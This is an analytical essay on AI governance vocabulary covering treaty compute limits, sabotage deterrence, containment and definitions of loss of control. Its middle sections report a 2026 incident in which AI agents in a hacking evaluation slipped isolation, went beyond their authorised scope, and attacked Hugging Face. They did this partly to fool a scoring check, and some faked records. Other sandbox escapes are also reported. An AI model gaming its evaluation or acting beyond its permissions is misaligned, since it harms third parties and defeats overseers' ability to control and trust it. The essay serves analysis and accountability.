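*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, specifies the kind of limits that the pause proposal leaves undefined. It would ban training runs above 10^24 computing operations and require owners to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) at a site open to international inspectors. If the treaty's council suspected a secret project, the host country would have 24 hours to let inspectors in. Members could respond to a violation with sanctions and, as a last resort, with sabotage or military strikes.

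The draft's preamble takes its promise of shared peaceful benefits from the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1970, which aims to stop more countries from acquiring nuclear weapons. The draft also cites the Iran deal and several US–Soviet treaties as precedents. The NPT is an awkward model, as the annotations acknowledge. It probably limited the number of nuclear states, but India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea still acquired nuclear weapons. The draft treats a single superintelligence as comparable in danger to a nuclear war, so on its own assumptions it could not tolerate even one such failure. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) regards START, the US–Soviet treaty of 1991 that limited existing arsenals, as perhaps the closest precedent. START had detailed verification methods but let either side withdraw with six months' notice.

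### How better algorithms use up the margin

The draft's two limits fit together. An H100 performs up to 990 trillion operations a second, so 16 of them would need

10^24 ÷ (16 × 9.9 × 10^14) ≈ 63 million seconds

or about 24 months to complete a training run at the limit. Real chips run below their maximum speed, so the run would take longer in practice.

Suppose that a model trained with 10^24 operations by today's methods would just cross the forbidden line, and that a cheat has 16 unmonitored chips. Suppose also that algorithms keep improving at the rate Cunningham and colleagues estimated, so that the computation needed for the same result falls by two-thirds each year. If the cheat starts t years into the pause with the methods then available, the run takes 24 ÷ 3^t months.

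| Years into the pause | Months needed with 16 chips | Chips that would need 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 16 |
| 1 | 8 | 5.3 |
| 2 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.6 |

Breakout time, originally 24 months, falls below a year in less than eight months. To keep it at 24 months, inspectors would have to monitor every H100 by the third year. If a research ban slowed algorithmic improvement to 50 per cent a year, a cheat would still need about seven months at that point. This is why the draft treaty restricts research as well as chips, and lets its director-general tighten the limits immediately in an emergency. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) also restricts research that contributes to frontier AI. Such a ban is hard to enforce because a new algorithm can be written down in a notebook.

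More computing power has the same effect. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, modelled a pause between a leading country and a rival six months behind. At first, the rival would need 12 months to catch up in secret, because it had made most of its progress by learning from the leader's advances, which have now stopped. But both countries keep adding chips during the pause, doubling their computing power every six months. By month 24, the rival could catch up in 5.74 months, although neither country's AI has improved.

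Gan then asked how long an agreement would remain worth its cost. As the time to respond gets shorter, countries have to spend more on monitoring to deter cheating. In the example, that spending exceeds the benefits of cooperation after month 18.9. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last until month 31.8. If monitoring cost twice as much, the agreement could not begin. Gan chose the inputs for illustration, so the dates are not forecasts, but they show that a five-year pause, such as one proposed by the AI Futures Project, needs limits that get stricter or monitoring that gets cheaper.

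### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) borrowed a different idea from the nuclear age, mutual assured destruction (MAD), under which neither superpower dared launch a nuclear attack because the other could destroy it in return. They proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which a country that tries to dominate the world through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project, whether by quietly corrupting a training run, by bombing a data centre, or by something in between. They argued that this already describes the position of the AI superpowers, and that governments could make it more stable by agreeing on stages of escalation and building data centres far from cities.

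Despite the similar names, MAD and MAIM differ in timing. Under MAD, a state threatens to retaliate after an attack, but under MAIM, a rival must act before the project succeeds. MAIM therefore works only if the breakout time is longer than the time it takes to notice a breakout and stop it, which makes it more like the Iran deal than like MAD.

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) questions whether governments would notice in time. Spies can count chips and data centres, but a better algorithm may matter as much and be invisible from outside. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a model that had cost far less to develop than those of its US competitors. Progress may also come in bursts and across many laboratories. A government could mistake chips bought for a national cloud service for a bid for superintelligence,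 and attack. Spying might make matters worse, since an agent who can monitor a rival's project can also steal from it.

Hendrycks and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection and called for ways to distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary ones. But *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cautions that such methods need substantial time for testing, which governments may not have if they start only after a catastrophe.

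### Scorpions, drivers and a room full of petrol

In *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors* (September 2026), the Bloomberg columnist Andreas Kluth compared two images of the Cold War. In 1953 the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer likened the superpowers to two scorpions in a bottle, each able to kill the other only at the risk of its own life. Game theorists often paired this image with the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better by betraying the other, although both would gain by cooperating. Kluth thought the dilemma too optimistic for AI, because its players can learn to cooperate if they meet repeatedly.

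He preferred an image from the strategist Thomas Schelling, of two enemies holding matches in a room full of petrol. Neither would start a fire on purpose, but either might start one by accident. Kluth linked this to the game of Chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses.

A government that is certain its rival will race should race too in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but in Chicken it should swerve, since losing is better than crashing. Neither game fits the worst case Kluth has in mind, because a driver who swerves survives, while a country that stops developing AI could still be destroyed in a catastrophe caused by its rival.

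### Does the term fit AI?

"Breakout" makes people the actors, which "takeoff" and "explosion" do not. It implies that somebody decides to cheat and that other people have time to stop them. The term suits a secret state project well but an accident badly, since a company could cross the threshold during permitted research without deciding to, whereas nobody accumulates 25 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium by mistake. It also doesn't cover a system that acts against its developers' wishes. The Modern War Institute at West Point observes that nuclear security is ultimately about controlling people, while AI safety also involves controlling a system that might outwit them. Kluth admits that his metaphors also fail once the AI models themselves become players.

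The term also assumes a measurable threshold. Inspectors can weigh uranium and test its enrichment, and a decade of IAEA reports established how fast Iran's older centrifuges worked. Governments can count the operations in a training run, but the count is only a proxy for what a model can do, and better algorithms keep changing how much capability a given number of operations produces. The Modern War Institute recalls that American and British weather aircraft detected the first Soviet nuclear test by collecting radioactive particles on paper filters. The institute expects no equivalent for superintelligence, which people may recognise only gradually.

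The assumption of a scarce input holds best for new chips, because so few companies can make them. It fails for trained models, because a thief can copy a model's weights and leave the original in place, which is impossible with uranium. Inspectors could weigh the uranium that Iran shipped abroad, but a company that deletes a model has no comparable way to prove that nobody kept a copy.

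## Containment, escape and "rogue" AI in the 2026 incidents

For decades, people used "breakout" in the sense of escape, along with words such as "box", "containment" and "rogue", to discuss hypothetical superintelligent machines. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, journalists, researchers and OpenAI itself had to find words for a real incident.

### From the AI box to the fault tree

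The "AI box" is a thought experiment about a superintelligent program on a computer whose only connection to the outside world is a text conversation with a human gatekeeper. The question is whether the program could talk the gatekeeper into letting it out, with the technical barriers assumed to hold. Yudkowsky played the AI in several role-plays of this scenario in the early 2000s, and some of the gatekeepers gave in. He did not publish the conversations, so nobody else can judge his arguments.

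Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, used "containment" for much more than a box. They drew a fault tree, a kind of diagram that engineers use to work out how a nuclear power station could fail. The disaster stands at the top, and the branches below it show which events would have to combine to produce it. In their tree, a superintelligence causes a global catastrophe only if six conditions all hold:

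- An AI can in fact reach superintelligence by improving itself.
- Somebody builds an AI that is able to start doing so.
- Containment fails.
- People fail to give the AI safe goals.
- The AI does not make its own goals safe.
- Nothing deters it from acting on unsafe goals.

Barrett and Baum define containment as any measure that restricts an AI's effects on the world enough to keep it from gaining a "decisive strategic advantage", Bostrom's term for enough superiority to dominate the world completely. Most of the measures this covers have little to do with enclosing the AI. The definition includes limits on takeoff, such as preventing an AI from starting to improve itself, and confinement, meaning restrictions in the AI's own hardware or software, such as a design that can only answer questions. It also includes other AIs that police the first one, and technology that enhances people so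 that they can keep up.

In *A Cyber Science Based Ontology for Artificial General Intelligence Containment*, Pittman and Soboleski (2018) complained that writers on containment had no agreed definitions and saw danger through an "anthropomorphic lens". They said these writers assumed that a human-level AI would harm people intentionally, and wanted a "zero-sum" outcome in which the humans win. Pittman and Soboleski's own account is also partly binary, since it treats autonomy as something an agent either has or lacks. They also called a group of AIs a "swarm", the word some of OpenAI's agents used for themselves in 2026.

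Engineers don't have to make any of these assumptions to build a sandbox. They also sandbox ordinary programs in case they have bugs, without assuming that the programs want to get out.

### What happened in July 2026

Two detailed accounts of the attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers store and share AI models and datasets, appeared on August 26. OpenAI published *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, and the three spent six days on OpenAI's premises.

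OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of tasks that tests how well AI agents can attack software. Each agent had to break into a target program through a specific flaw and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves success. OpenAI had left out some of the safeguards it uses for its public models to see what the agents could do without them. The agents were not allowed to access the internet and were supposed to work in isolation from each other.

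Many of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents later discussed with each other were among those 198. On July 8 an agent with an impossible task found a way to leave messages where other agents could read them. By July 13 about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They had also found ways onto the internet, and about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face, running their own commands on dozens of its servers and obtaining some private data. About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack were copies of a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale.

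The attack on Hugging Face did not improve the agents' scores. Within hours of making contact, they had worked out how to produce correct flags without doing the tasks. But some had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained the flags. They spent the following days looking for ways to fool that check, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the agents could have submitted the flags they already had.

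Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16 without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI noticed on July 19, by which time the agents had gained administrator access to one of its research clusters, and it admitted its part in the attack on July 21. In late May, one of its teams had seen agents leaving messages and reaching the internet. In early July, the agents' activity knocked out a shared service, and security staff rebuilt it, incidentally erasing the messages. Those who led the repair did not know what the messages meant, and testing resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed several signs and failed to act on them.

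METR explains the limits of its account at length. OpenAI chose the dates METR could study and could remove confidential details, and METR agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards. METR had about 1,300 transcripts, most far too long to read, so it delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack.

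### Warning shot, attack, escape

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". A literal warning shot is fired deliberately and aimed to miss, whereas this incident was unintended and affected Hugging Face. In debates about AI safety, the phrase has a looser sense: an accident bad enough to alert people but small enough to survive. *Going rogue*, by the mathematician Olle Häggström, uses it in this sense when it calls the incident the clearest warning shot so far. OpenAI described the incident as a warning "for us and for the world", which counts the company among those warned, although it also ran the test.

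Wijk and colleagues mostly used the terms "attack" and "hacking incident", and called the message board "unsanctioned". These terms describe what the agents did to somebody else and whether they had permission, so they would apply equally well if there had been no sandbox.

The press preferred the language of prison escape. Khaleej Times' *Has AI become too powerful?* (2026), a report from the news agency AFP, began with a model that "broke out of a locked-down test". The Economist wrote that the models "broke free from the laboratory" in an article that Hindustan Times republished as *Why the OpenAI escape is the most worrying AI mishap yet*. The former OpenAI board member Helen Toner (2026) similarly wrote that the models had "escaped confinement" and carried out the first cyberattack that AI had conceived, designed and executed. Headlines went further, and Cluley (2026), in *OpenAI's AI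 "goes rogue" and hacks Hugging Face*, collected several, including "Humanity is no longer in control of its most awesome creation."

"Escape" accurately describes how the agents got past the controls OpenAI had set up to keep them off the internet, but it is less accurate about where they were afterwards. An escaped prisoner has left the cell, whereas OpenAI's account does not describe any model copying itself to outside computers and running there. The agents sent commands to other people's machines while their own runs continued inside OpenAI's test, more like a prisoner who runs a fraud from a smuggled telephone. When a large number of runs ended early on July 12, activity against Hugging Face dropped sharply. OpenAI began stopping the remaining runs on July 19, once it had noticed the activity. The word "escape" may therefore lead readers to think the agents were harder to stop than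 they were, and to overlook how long it took anyone to try. However, stopping a run does not bring back data that an agent has already copied.

"Escape" also suggests that the agents wanted to be free. Jeffrey Ladish, whose organisation Palisade Research tests AI models, told AFP in July that the model seemed to have got out "before it even had a plan of what to do with internet access". He thought this almost predictable, because freedom helps a system pursue whatever goal it has. Later evidence partly supports him. Of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, 66 gave a general interest in shared infrastructure or login details among their reasons. But 97 sought information about the scorer or access to it. They were trying to pass a test, and any access they gained was useful for that. The AI analysis agents produced these counts, and Wijk and colleagues had no time to check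 them closely.

Containment failed here for days in the everyday sense of keeping a system's effects inside a chosen boundary, but it never failed under Barrett and Baum's older definition, because no AI gained a decisive strategic advantage. A company that reports "no containment failure" should specify which sense it means.

### The laboratory comparison

Andrew Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told AFP that companies should treat test environments like biocontainment labs, which keep viruses and bacteria from escaping. This comparison has advantages over the prison metaphor. It doesn't require a theory of what AI systems want, because nobody thinks a virus wants to get out. When a virus does get out, people ask what the laboratory did wrong. Biologists also use four standard safety levels to match their precautions to the danger of the organism,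 whereas OpenAI monitored its most capable hacking agents less than it monitored its own staff's coding assistants.

The comparison with a laboratory leak understates how hard the agents were to contain. A virus does not look for the weakest seal in the building or tell other viruses where it is. OpenAI had tested this sandbox, and the agents still found flaws that nobody had known about. The comparison also overstates the danger after a leak, because an escaped virus can multiply in people who have never been near the laboratory, and no one can switch it off. It may also remind readers of the dispute over whether Covid-19 came from a laboratory, but in this case OpenAI has admitted the leak.

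Biologists can keep a laboratory sealed because the organism needs nothing from outside. OpenAI's agents needed software, so the company allowed their sandboxes one connection, to an internal service that supplied it. Gang Wang, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, suggested cutting the internet connection entirely, and a researcher quoted in Scientific American thought OpenAI should probably have found a way to separate its tests physically from all other networks. Dan Lahav, whose company Irregular specialises in the security of advanced AI, called safe testing "a very hard research challenge". Lohn wants companies to keep testing models with their guardrails lowered, so that people learn in advance what the models can do.

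### When somebody left the door open

Headlines made other incidents in 2026 sound alike, but the incidents differed in whether the model had been confined in the first place. In March, according to AFP, developers affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba found one of their models trying to mine cryptocurrency after it had connected to an outside server without permission. In April, a safety researcher at Anthropic received an email from Mythos, a model the company was testing, saying that it had got out of its sandbox. The Economist describes this as part of an evaluation of the model's hacking ability, but adds that Mythos was not supposed to have unrestricted internet access. Mythos did not go on to attack anyone.

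A different kind of case came to light at the end of July. Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) that Anthropic's models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. The environments in these tests, and in others that Meta and Google disclosed, were still connected to the internet.

| Incident | Was there a barrier? | Did the AI cross it? | Did anyone authorise the act? | Whose failure was it? |
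|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's tests, July | Yes | Yes | No | OpenAI's, in isolation, monitoring and training |
| Anthropic's Mythos test, April | Yes | Yes | In part; it was a hacking test, but without open internet access | Anthropic's, in isolation |
| Alibaba-affiliated model, March | Not reported | Not reported | No | Unclear |
| Anthropic, Meta and Google tests with a live connection | No | There was none to cross | No, but nothing prevented it | Whoever set up the test |

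"Escape" fits the two cases in which the AI crossed a barrier. It fits the Mythos case better, because a model that gets out during a test of its hacking ability has done roughly what the testers were measuring. The word is wrong for the tests with a live connection, because the AI had no barrier to cross. Testers can fix an open connection by closing it, but when a model crosses a barrier, they have to find out why it did so and how strong a barrier it can get past.

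This does not make the open-gate incidents harmless. Anthropic's models did not cross any barrier Anthropic had set, but they did get past the defences of three organisations that had not agreed to take part in a test. "Break-in" accurately describes both these incidents and the attack on Hugging Face. It mattered little to Hugging Face whether its attackers had first escaped from somewhere else.

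Such events may be common. The Decoder reported that METR had documented dozens of incidents of agent misbehaviour across all the major AI companies, and had cited cases from Anthropic in which agents got out of sandboxes to cheat on tasks. By September OpenAI had disclosed six more instances of what it called unexpected or concerning behaviour. Unless the companies report whether each incident involved a barrier, nobody can tell from the number of "escapes" whether models are getting better at defeating sandboxes or companies are getting worse at building them.

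### The case against "rogue"

Many journalists called the agents "rogue", and so did an executive at Modal, a cloud company whose customer's account the agents had used, according to the programmer Simon Willison. Willison (2026) files such events under "accidental cyberattacks". In October the media scholar Anika Collier Navaroli argued against the word "rogue" in *AI Can’t Really ‘Go Rogue’* (2026), part of her advice column for reporters in Columbia Journalism Review. She described a young relative who got onto a hotel's Wi-Fi without asking anyone, having learned on an earlier holiday that the password was only a surname and a room number. She wrote that the child had good pattern recognition and plenty of motivation, and that nobody would say the child had escaped containment or attained superintelligence.

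Her main worry is accountability. She argues that when companies give their products human characteristics, they draw attention away from flaws that people designed into them, and that reporters who borrow the companies' language make this worse. She quotes the Associated Press's September warning to journalists: "Artificial intelligence systems do not think, feel, want, or understand." Reporters should explain what a system does and how well, and name the people who built it and those it could affect. She also advises them to consult experts, including critics of AI such as Emily Bender and the artist Eryk Salvaggio, who wrote *Models Don't Go Rogue* in Cybernetic Forests.

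The hotel story resembles a test with a live internet connection, because the hotel gives its password to every guest and the child only used access meant for guests. It fits the Hugging Face incident less well, since Hugging Face had not opened its servers to OpenAI's agents. The story also supports Navaroli's point about human language less than Navaroli wants, because a child does think, want and understand. If the comparison is good, reporters may need more of those verbs to describe AI, and if it is bad, it does not show that "rogue" is absurd.

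Other critics focused on the sandbox. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, said that basic engineering practice could have prevented the incident. She called talk of autonomy a "convenient framing" that lets OpenAI avoid responsibility while advertising its models. In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, the legal scholar Kate Klonick (2026) argued that self-serving hype leads regulators to the wrong fixes. The journalist Eoin Higgins (2026) took the strongest position, arguing in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives* that the agents had not been "cheating" or "hacking". In his account, OpenAI had failed to restrict them properly, and they followed a logical path to an outside server. He added that METR's conclusions deserve caution because METR could not examine the safeguards.

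Higgins is right about METR's remit, and OpenAI's own account supports much of what Khlaaf says. The company had software that reads a model's written reasoning and raises an alarm, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI calculates that the software's current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. It also found that agents were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure on ExploitGym when given the instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT.

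### More than a misconfiguration

A sandbox fault explains how agents could reach the internet, but not why hundreds of them then attacked the same company. According to Higgins, the agents coordinated because they had been instructed to, but Wijk and colleagues found that OpenAI had meant to isolate them from each other and that they organised themselves anyway. One agent sent hundreds of assignments to others. Agents could post "HOLD" to ask the rest to wait, or "VETO" to block a plan, and others often complied. After one agent mistakenly posted under another's name, several began to sign their messages cryptographically. Some agreed to experiments that would probably ruin their own chance of passing, because the results would help the others.

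In the transcripts, many agents also wrote in their reasoning that they had no permission. One noted: "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." This contradicts an early, kinder reading in Fortune (2026), which reported in July, before METR had seen any transcripts, that the AI "didn't know it was hacking". Fortune relied partly on a Hugging Face employee who thought that the agent had been cautious and "wasn't trying to break things", and the agents may indeed have avoided damage. Of 533 agents already active on the message board, over 90 per cent joined the attack. A few refused, including one that decided the activity was malicious and that it should stay out.

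Those refusals are the best evidence that the faulty sandbox was not the only cause, because the agents that refused had found the same opening and read the same messages as the others. OpenAI describes another agent that stopped because its instructions did not cover real systems outside the test. A second agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated the message as authorisation and carried on. A secure sandbox would have prevented this, and so would an agent that knew whose instructions to follow. OpenAI now says it is working on both.

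Training can explain some of this behaviour without any mutiny by the models. OpenAI trains models to work in teams on some tasks, and it believes that the unauthorised messages began as a side effect. In a training run that contributed to the research model, agents probed the limits of their environment more and more often, and training rewarded them for it. This explanation makes the behaviour a property of the model, so developers will have to guard against it in the next sandbox too.

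### Do the verbs describe the behaviour?

The dispute over "rogue" AI, like Bender and Inie's case against human-like language, mixes two questions. One is whether verbs such as "attack", "decide" and "know" accurately describe what the software does. The other is whether they shift blame away from the company.

The evidence supports some verbs better than others. The records show agents sending messages, dividing up work and attacking servers, and describing these actions requires no opinion about machine minds. Saying that agents "knew" the attack was out of scope assumes more, because the transcripts contain only written reasoning. It is safest to say that agents wrote that the attack was out of scope and then went ahead. Wijk and colleagues chose "knew" based on sweeps of only 10 to 30 transcripts at a time. Still, the word is a useful shorthand, since a few agents did change course after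 writing such a sentence.

The word "deceived" is accurate only if the writer specifies who or what was deceived. Agents worked hard to mislead the scoring program, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts contain faked records, all of them small trials. But according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. A headline about AI that deceives its makers would go beyond this evidence.

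"Rogue" implies more than the other terms. The Indian Express summarises an article in which Salvaggio objects that words such as "rogue" and "scheming" imply an intention that the behaviour may not establish. The newspaper also reports the view of the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They admit that companies have neglected basic controls more than the two had expected and that agents have become better at exploiting weak environments. But they argue that the agents were still trying to complete tasks that people had given them, that people could intervene, and that there is little sign so far of agents having lasting goals of their own. This is mostly right, but OpenAI found that some agents stopped considering their own tasks and worked for the group, collecting whatever access might be useful to it. "Rogue" fits if it means acting outside one's authority, as a rogue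 police officer does, but neither account supports using it to mean turning against one's makers.

The Associated Press rule against saying that AI systems want or understand things prevents the worst headlines, but it leaves reporters with little to say about why the agents acted as they did. METR has asked for independent investigations of such incidents to examine the "motives" behind the behaviour and how training produced them. An investigator who could not mention motives, even in quotation marks, would find it hard to ask why one agent refused and another did not.

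### Do they shift the blame?

Calling an agent "rogue" need not excuse its employer. In 1995 the "rogue trader" Nick Leeson ruined Barings, a British bank, with bets he had hidden from his managers. Investigators blamed both Leeson and the managers who had failed to supervise him.

AI companies could still benefit from the word "rogue", because liability under American law often depends on what a person intended. The Economist points out that the federal law against hacking punishes only intentional unauthorised access, and OpenAI did not intend its agents to enter Hugging Face. The chief executive of Hugging Face agreed that OpenAI had shown "no malicious intent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI told The Economist that many of the legal questions depend on what OpenAI knew or foresaw.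 Saying that "the agents went rogue" suggests that nobody could have known. But Toner wrote that AI developers had expected such an incident for a long time, and an OpenAI team had seen the first signs in May.

A California reporting rule creates a similar difficulty. Developers must report within 15 days if a model uses "deceptive techniques" to get around monitoring, but only if this happens outside the context of an evaluation. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the campaign group Encode AI, said it was unclear whether the Hugging Face breach qualified, since the agents were being evaluated but Hugging Face was not part of the evaluation. Calling the event an escape implies that it had left the context of the test, while calling it "a test that went wrong" implies that it was still part of the test.

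Petra Molnar, a lawyer at York University in Canada, thinks companies change how they describe AI to suit the occasion. She told The Indian Express that they present a system as autonomous, and themselves as its worried guardians, when the harm is spectacular, but call it a mere tool that some customer misused when the harm is ordinary and easy to trace. She calls this "responsibility laundering". If she is right, reporters who always called AI a tool would still help companies shift responsibility to customers.

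OpenAI's statement does some of what its critics feared. It refers to dangerous actions "that no human directed", which is true but also convenient for the company. But it also lists the monitors that were not running, the warnings that did not reach the right people and the training that rewarded bad habits. The newsletter Platformer, replying to readers who thought the affair was a marketing stunt, wrote that OpenAI lost control of its models, that they hacked one of its partners, and that the company did not notice for several days. The models are the subject of one of these clauses and OpenAI is the subject of the other two, so the wording does not excuse the company.

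Narayanan and Kapoor want companies to be liable for harm their agents do, in internal tests as well as in products, even if the companies did not intend it. Under such a rule, it would matter much less whether a court thought an agent had acted on its own. Until then, a reporter can follow most of Navaroli's advice and still describe what happened. The reporter could write, for example, "AI agents built by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face's servers during a test that the company was not properly monitoring, and some of them wrote beforehand that they had no permission."

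## How research and law define loss of control

It was mostly journalists who asked whether OpenAI's agents had gone "rogue". Lawmakers and official reports tend to use "loss of control" instead, and some companies now have legal duties that depend on that term. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on how to detect such events from public information, quotes an AI policy practitioner who called it "poorly defined to date". Taken literally, the term covers both a chatbot that gets around one of its guardrails and a machine that nobody can ever switch off again.

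### Five definitions side by side

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), chaired by Yoshua Bengio with contributions from over 100 experts, counts a scenario as loss of control only if at least one general-purpose AI system is running "outside of anyone's control" and people could regain control only at extreme cost, or not at all. The 2025 edition required that there be "no clear path to regaining control". The new wording clearly includes cases in which people know how to regain control but would cause severe harm by doing so, for example by shutting down a country's power grid.

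*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), from Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, contrasts the report's 2025 wording with a European definition. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) covers risks from "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Losing any one of these abilities, even temporarily, counts as loss of control. The definition also covers a model that staff can stop only nine times out of ten, because they cannot stop it reliably. The two definitions differ even though Bengio, who also chaired one of the Code's working groups, helped to produce both. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code as a voluntary tool that helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act.

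California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, requires developers of frontier models to report four kinds of "critical safety incidents". One is "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury", in the wording of a California Assembly analysis. The law does not define loss of control or specify who must have lost it. Unlike the Safety Report and the Code, it includes loss of control only when someone dies or is injured as a result.

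The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, published a fourth definition in February 2026. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) describes a hypothetical state in which an AI system strays so far from its authorised limits that its operator can no longer "prevent, constrain, or revert" outcomes that nobody wanted or intended. A few pages later, the definition refers instead to returning the system to an earlier safe state. The difference matters because an operator can often restore a program from a backup but cannot undo a payment it has made or recall data it has published.

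Apollo's own contribution is a scale with three degrees, of which it counts the upper two as loss of control.

| Definition | Who has lost something? | What have they lost? | Can they get it back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Everyone | Control of one or more AI systems | Only at extreme cost, if at all |
| EU Code of Practice | "Humans" | The ability to direct, modify or shut down a model reliably | Not specified |
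| SB 53 | Not specified | Control of a frontier model, with death or injury as a result | Not specified |
| IST | The human operator | The ability to prevent, limit or undo unwanted outcomes | Not the outcomes, on the first wording |
| Apollo, "Bounded" | Not specified | The ability to stop great damage easily | Yes, perhaps at great cost |
| Apollo, "Strict" | Humanity | Its future | Never |

None of the five definitions sets a minimum duration. The wording of the EU Code could cover an operator's inability to stop a system whether it lasts ten seconds or ten years. US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a broader definition in a September 2025 bill, which Stix and colleagues quote. It covers any AI system that "deviates from rules established by human designers or operators". Read literally, that includes a customer service program that offers a discount its rules forbid.

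### Apollo's three degrees

Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works by researchers to look for a common meaning of "loss of control". They found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four official definitions, but only 12 described an outcome specific enough for them to estimate its cost. They then classified events by severity (how many people an event affects and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to stop the AI system and the harm it has already set in motion). Persistence does not include repair, so a fire put out in an hour has low persistence even if it destroyed the house.

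- A Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience, and people can stop it easily. In one real case, a coding system deleted a company's database after its users had told it to change nothing. In another, OpenAI's agent Operator bought something although its user had asked it only to find the cheapest option.
- Bounded loss of control causes great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty. In one published scenario, an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, and hospitals and ports slow to a crawl before people manage to take the systems offline.
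- Strict loss of control is as severe as possible and permanent. Human extinction is the main example.

The boundaries between the degrees are sums of money. Bounded loss of control starts at $1.4 billion, which is the threshold the US Department of Homeland Security used in 2011 for deciding when a cyberattack on data was a national event, adjusted for inflation. Strict loss of control starts at an existential catastrophe, which Apollo's graph places at about $550 trillion. The graph converts costs into scores with the formula

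score = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) ÷ log₁₀(550 trillion)

An event that costs $1.4 billion scores 62, so bounded loss of control runs from 62 to 100. The cheapest of the 12 scenarios, at about $30 billion, scores 71. The scale is logarithmic, so an event at the top of the range costs nearly 400,000 times as much as one at the bottom.

Eight of the 12 scenarios fall in the Bounded range, four are Strict and none is a Deviation. Stix and colleagues infer that researchers do not use "loss of control" for small events, and that no event up to late 2025 qualified. The inference is weak because people who write scenarios about AI usually do so to warn of disasters. Road safety scenarios would also include few minor accidents, but a driver who skids on ice and only scratches a bumper has still lost control of the car.

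A more technical weakness is that the graph uses the same cost estimate for both severity and persistence. All 12 points therefore lie on one diagonal line, and persistence does not independently affect the classification. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that cost is an imperfect measure and consider severity and persistence roughly equivalent for these scenarios, but the two could differ greatly in other cases. An AI system might start a brief exchange of missiles and then obey an order to stop, or a harmless program might copy itself to so many computers that nobody could delete every copy.

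In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) adopts the Safety Report's definition but separates its two cases, in which regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. In the first case, governments need plans for containing the system and then removing the threat. In the second, such plans can't help, so governments have to prevent the situation by making infrastructure harder to seize. He notes that a permanent loss of control would not always lead to extinction or catastrophe. People might live on safely but have no say in what happens. Apollo's scale has no obvious place for that outcome, which is permanent but might not count as a loss when measured in dollars.

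### One burst pipe

An invented case shows how far the definitions differ. Suppose a town's water company uses an AI agent, built on a frontier model, to run its pumps. One night the agent raises the pressure against its instructions and ignores two commands to stop. After 40 minutes an engineer cuts the power to its server. By then a pipe has burst, the water has caused $3 million in damage, and a passer-by has slipped and broken an ankle.

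The Safety Report's definition does not cover this event, because one engineer regained control with a switch. The loss-of-control clause in SB 53 probably does, because someone suffered a bodily injury. The event scores 44 on Apollo's scale, so it is a Deviation and not a loss of control.

Small changes to the story change the answers. If nobody slips, the case falls outside the SB 53 clause, even though the agent has behaved the same way. In another version, 400 towns use the agent, it does $20 billion of damage to property, and the water companies have to shut off the supply for three weeks to remove the agent.

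| Version | Safety Report | SB 53 clause | Apollo |
|---|---|---|---|
| One town, $3 million, broken ankle | No | Probably yes | No (Deviation) |
| One town, $3 million, nobody hurt | No | No | No (Deviation) |
| 400 towns, $20 billion, nobody hurt | Probably yes | No | Yes (Bounded) |

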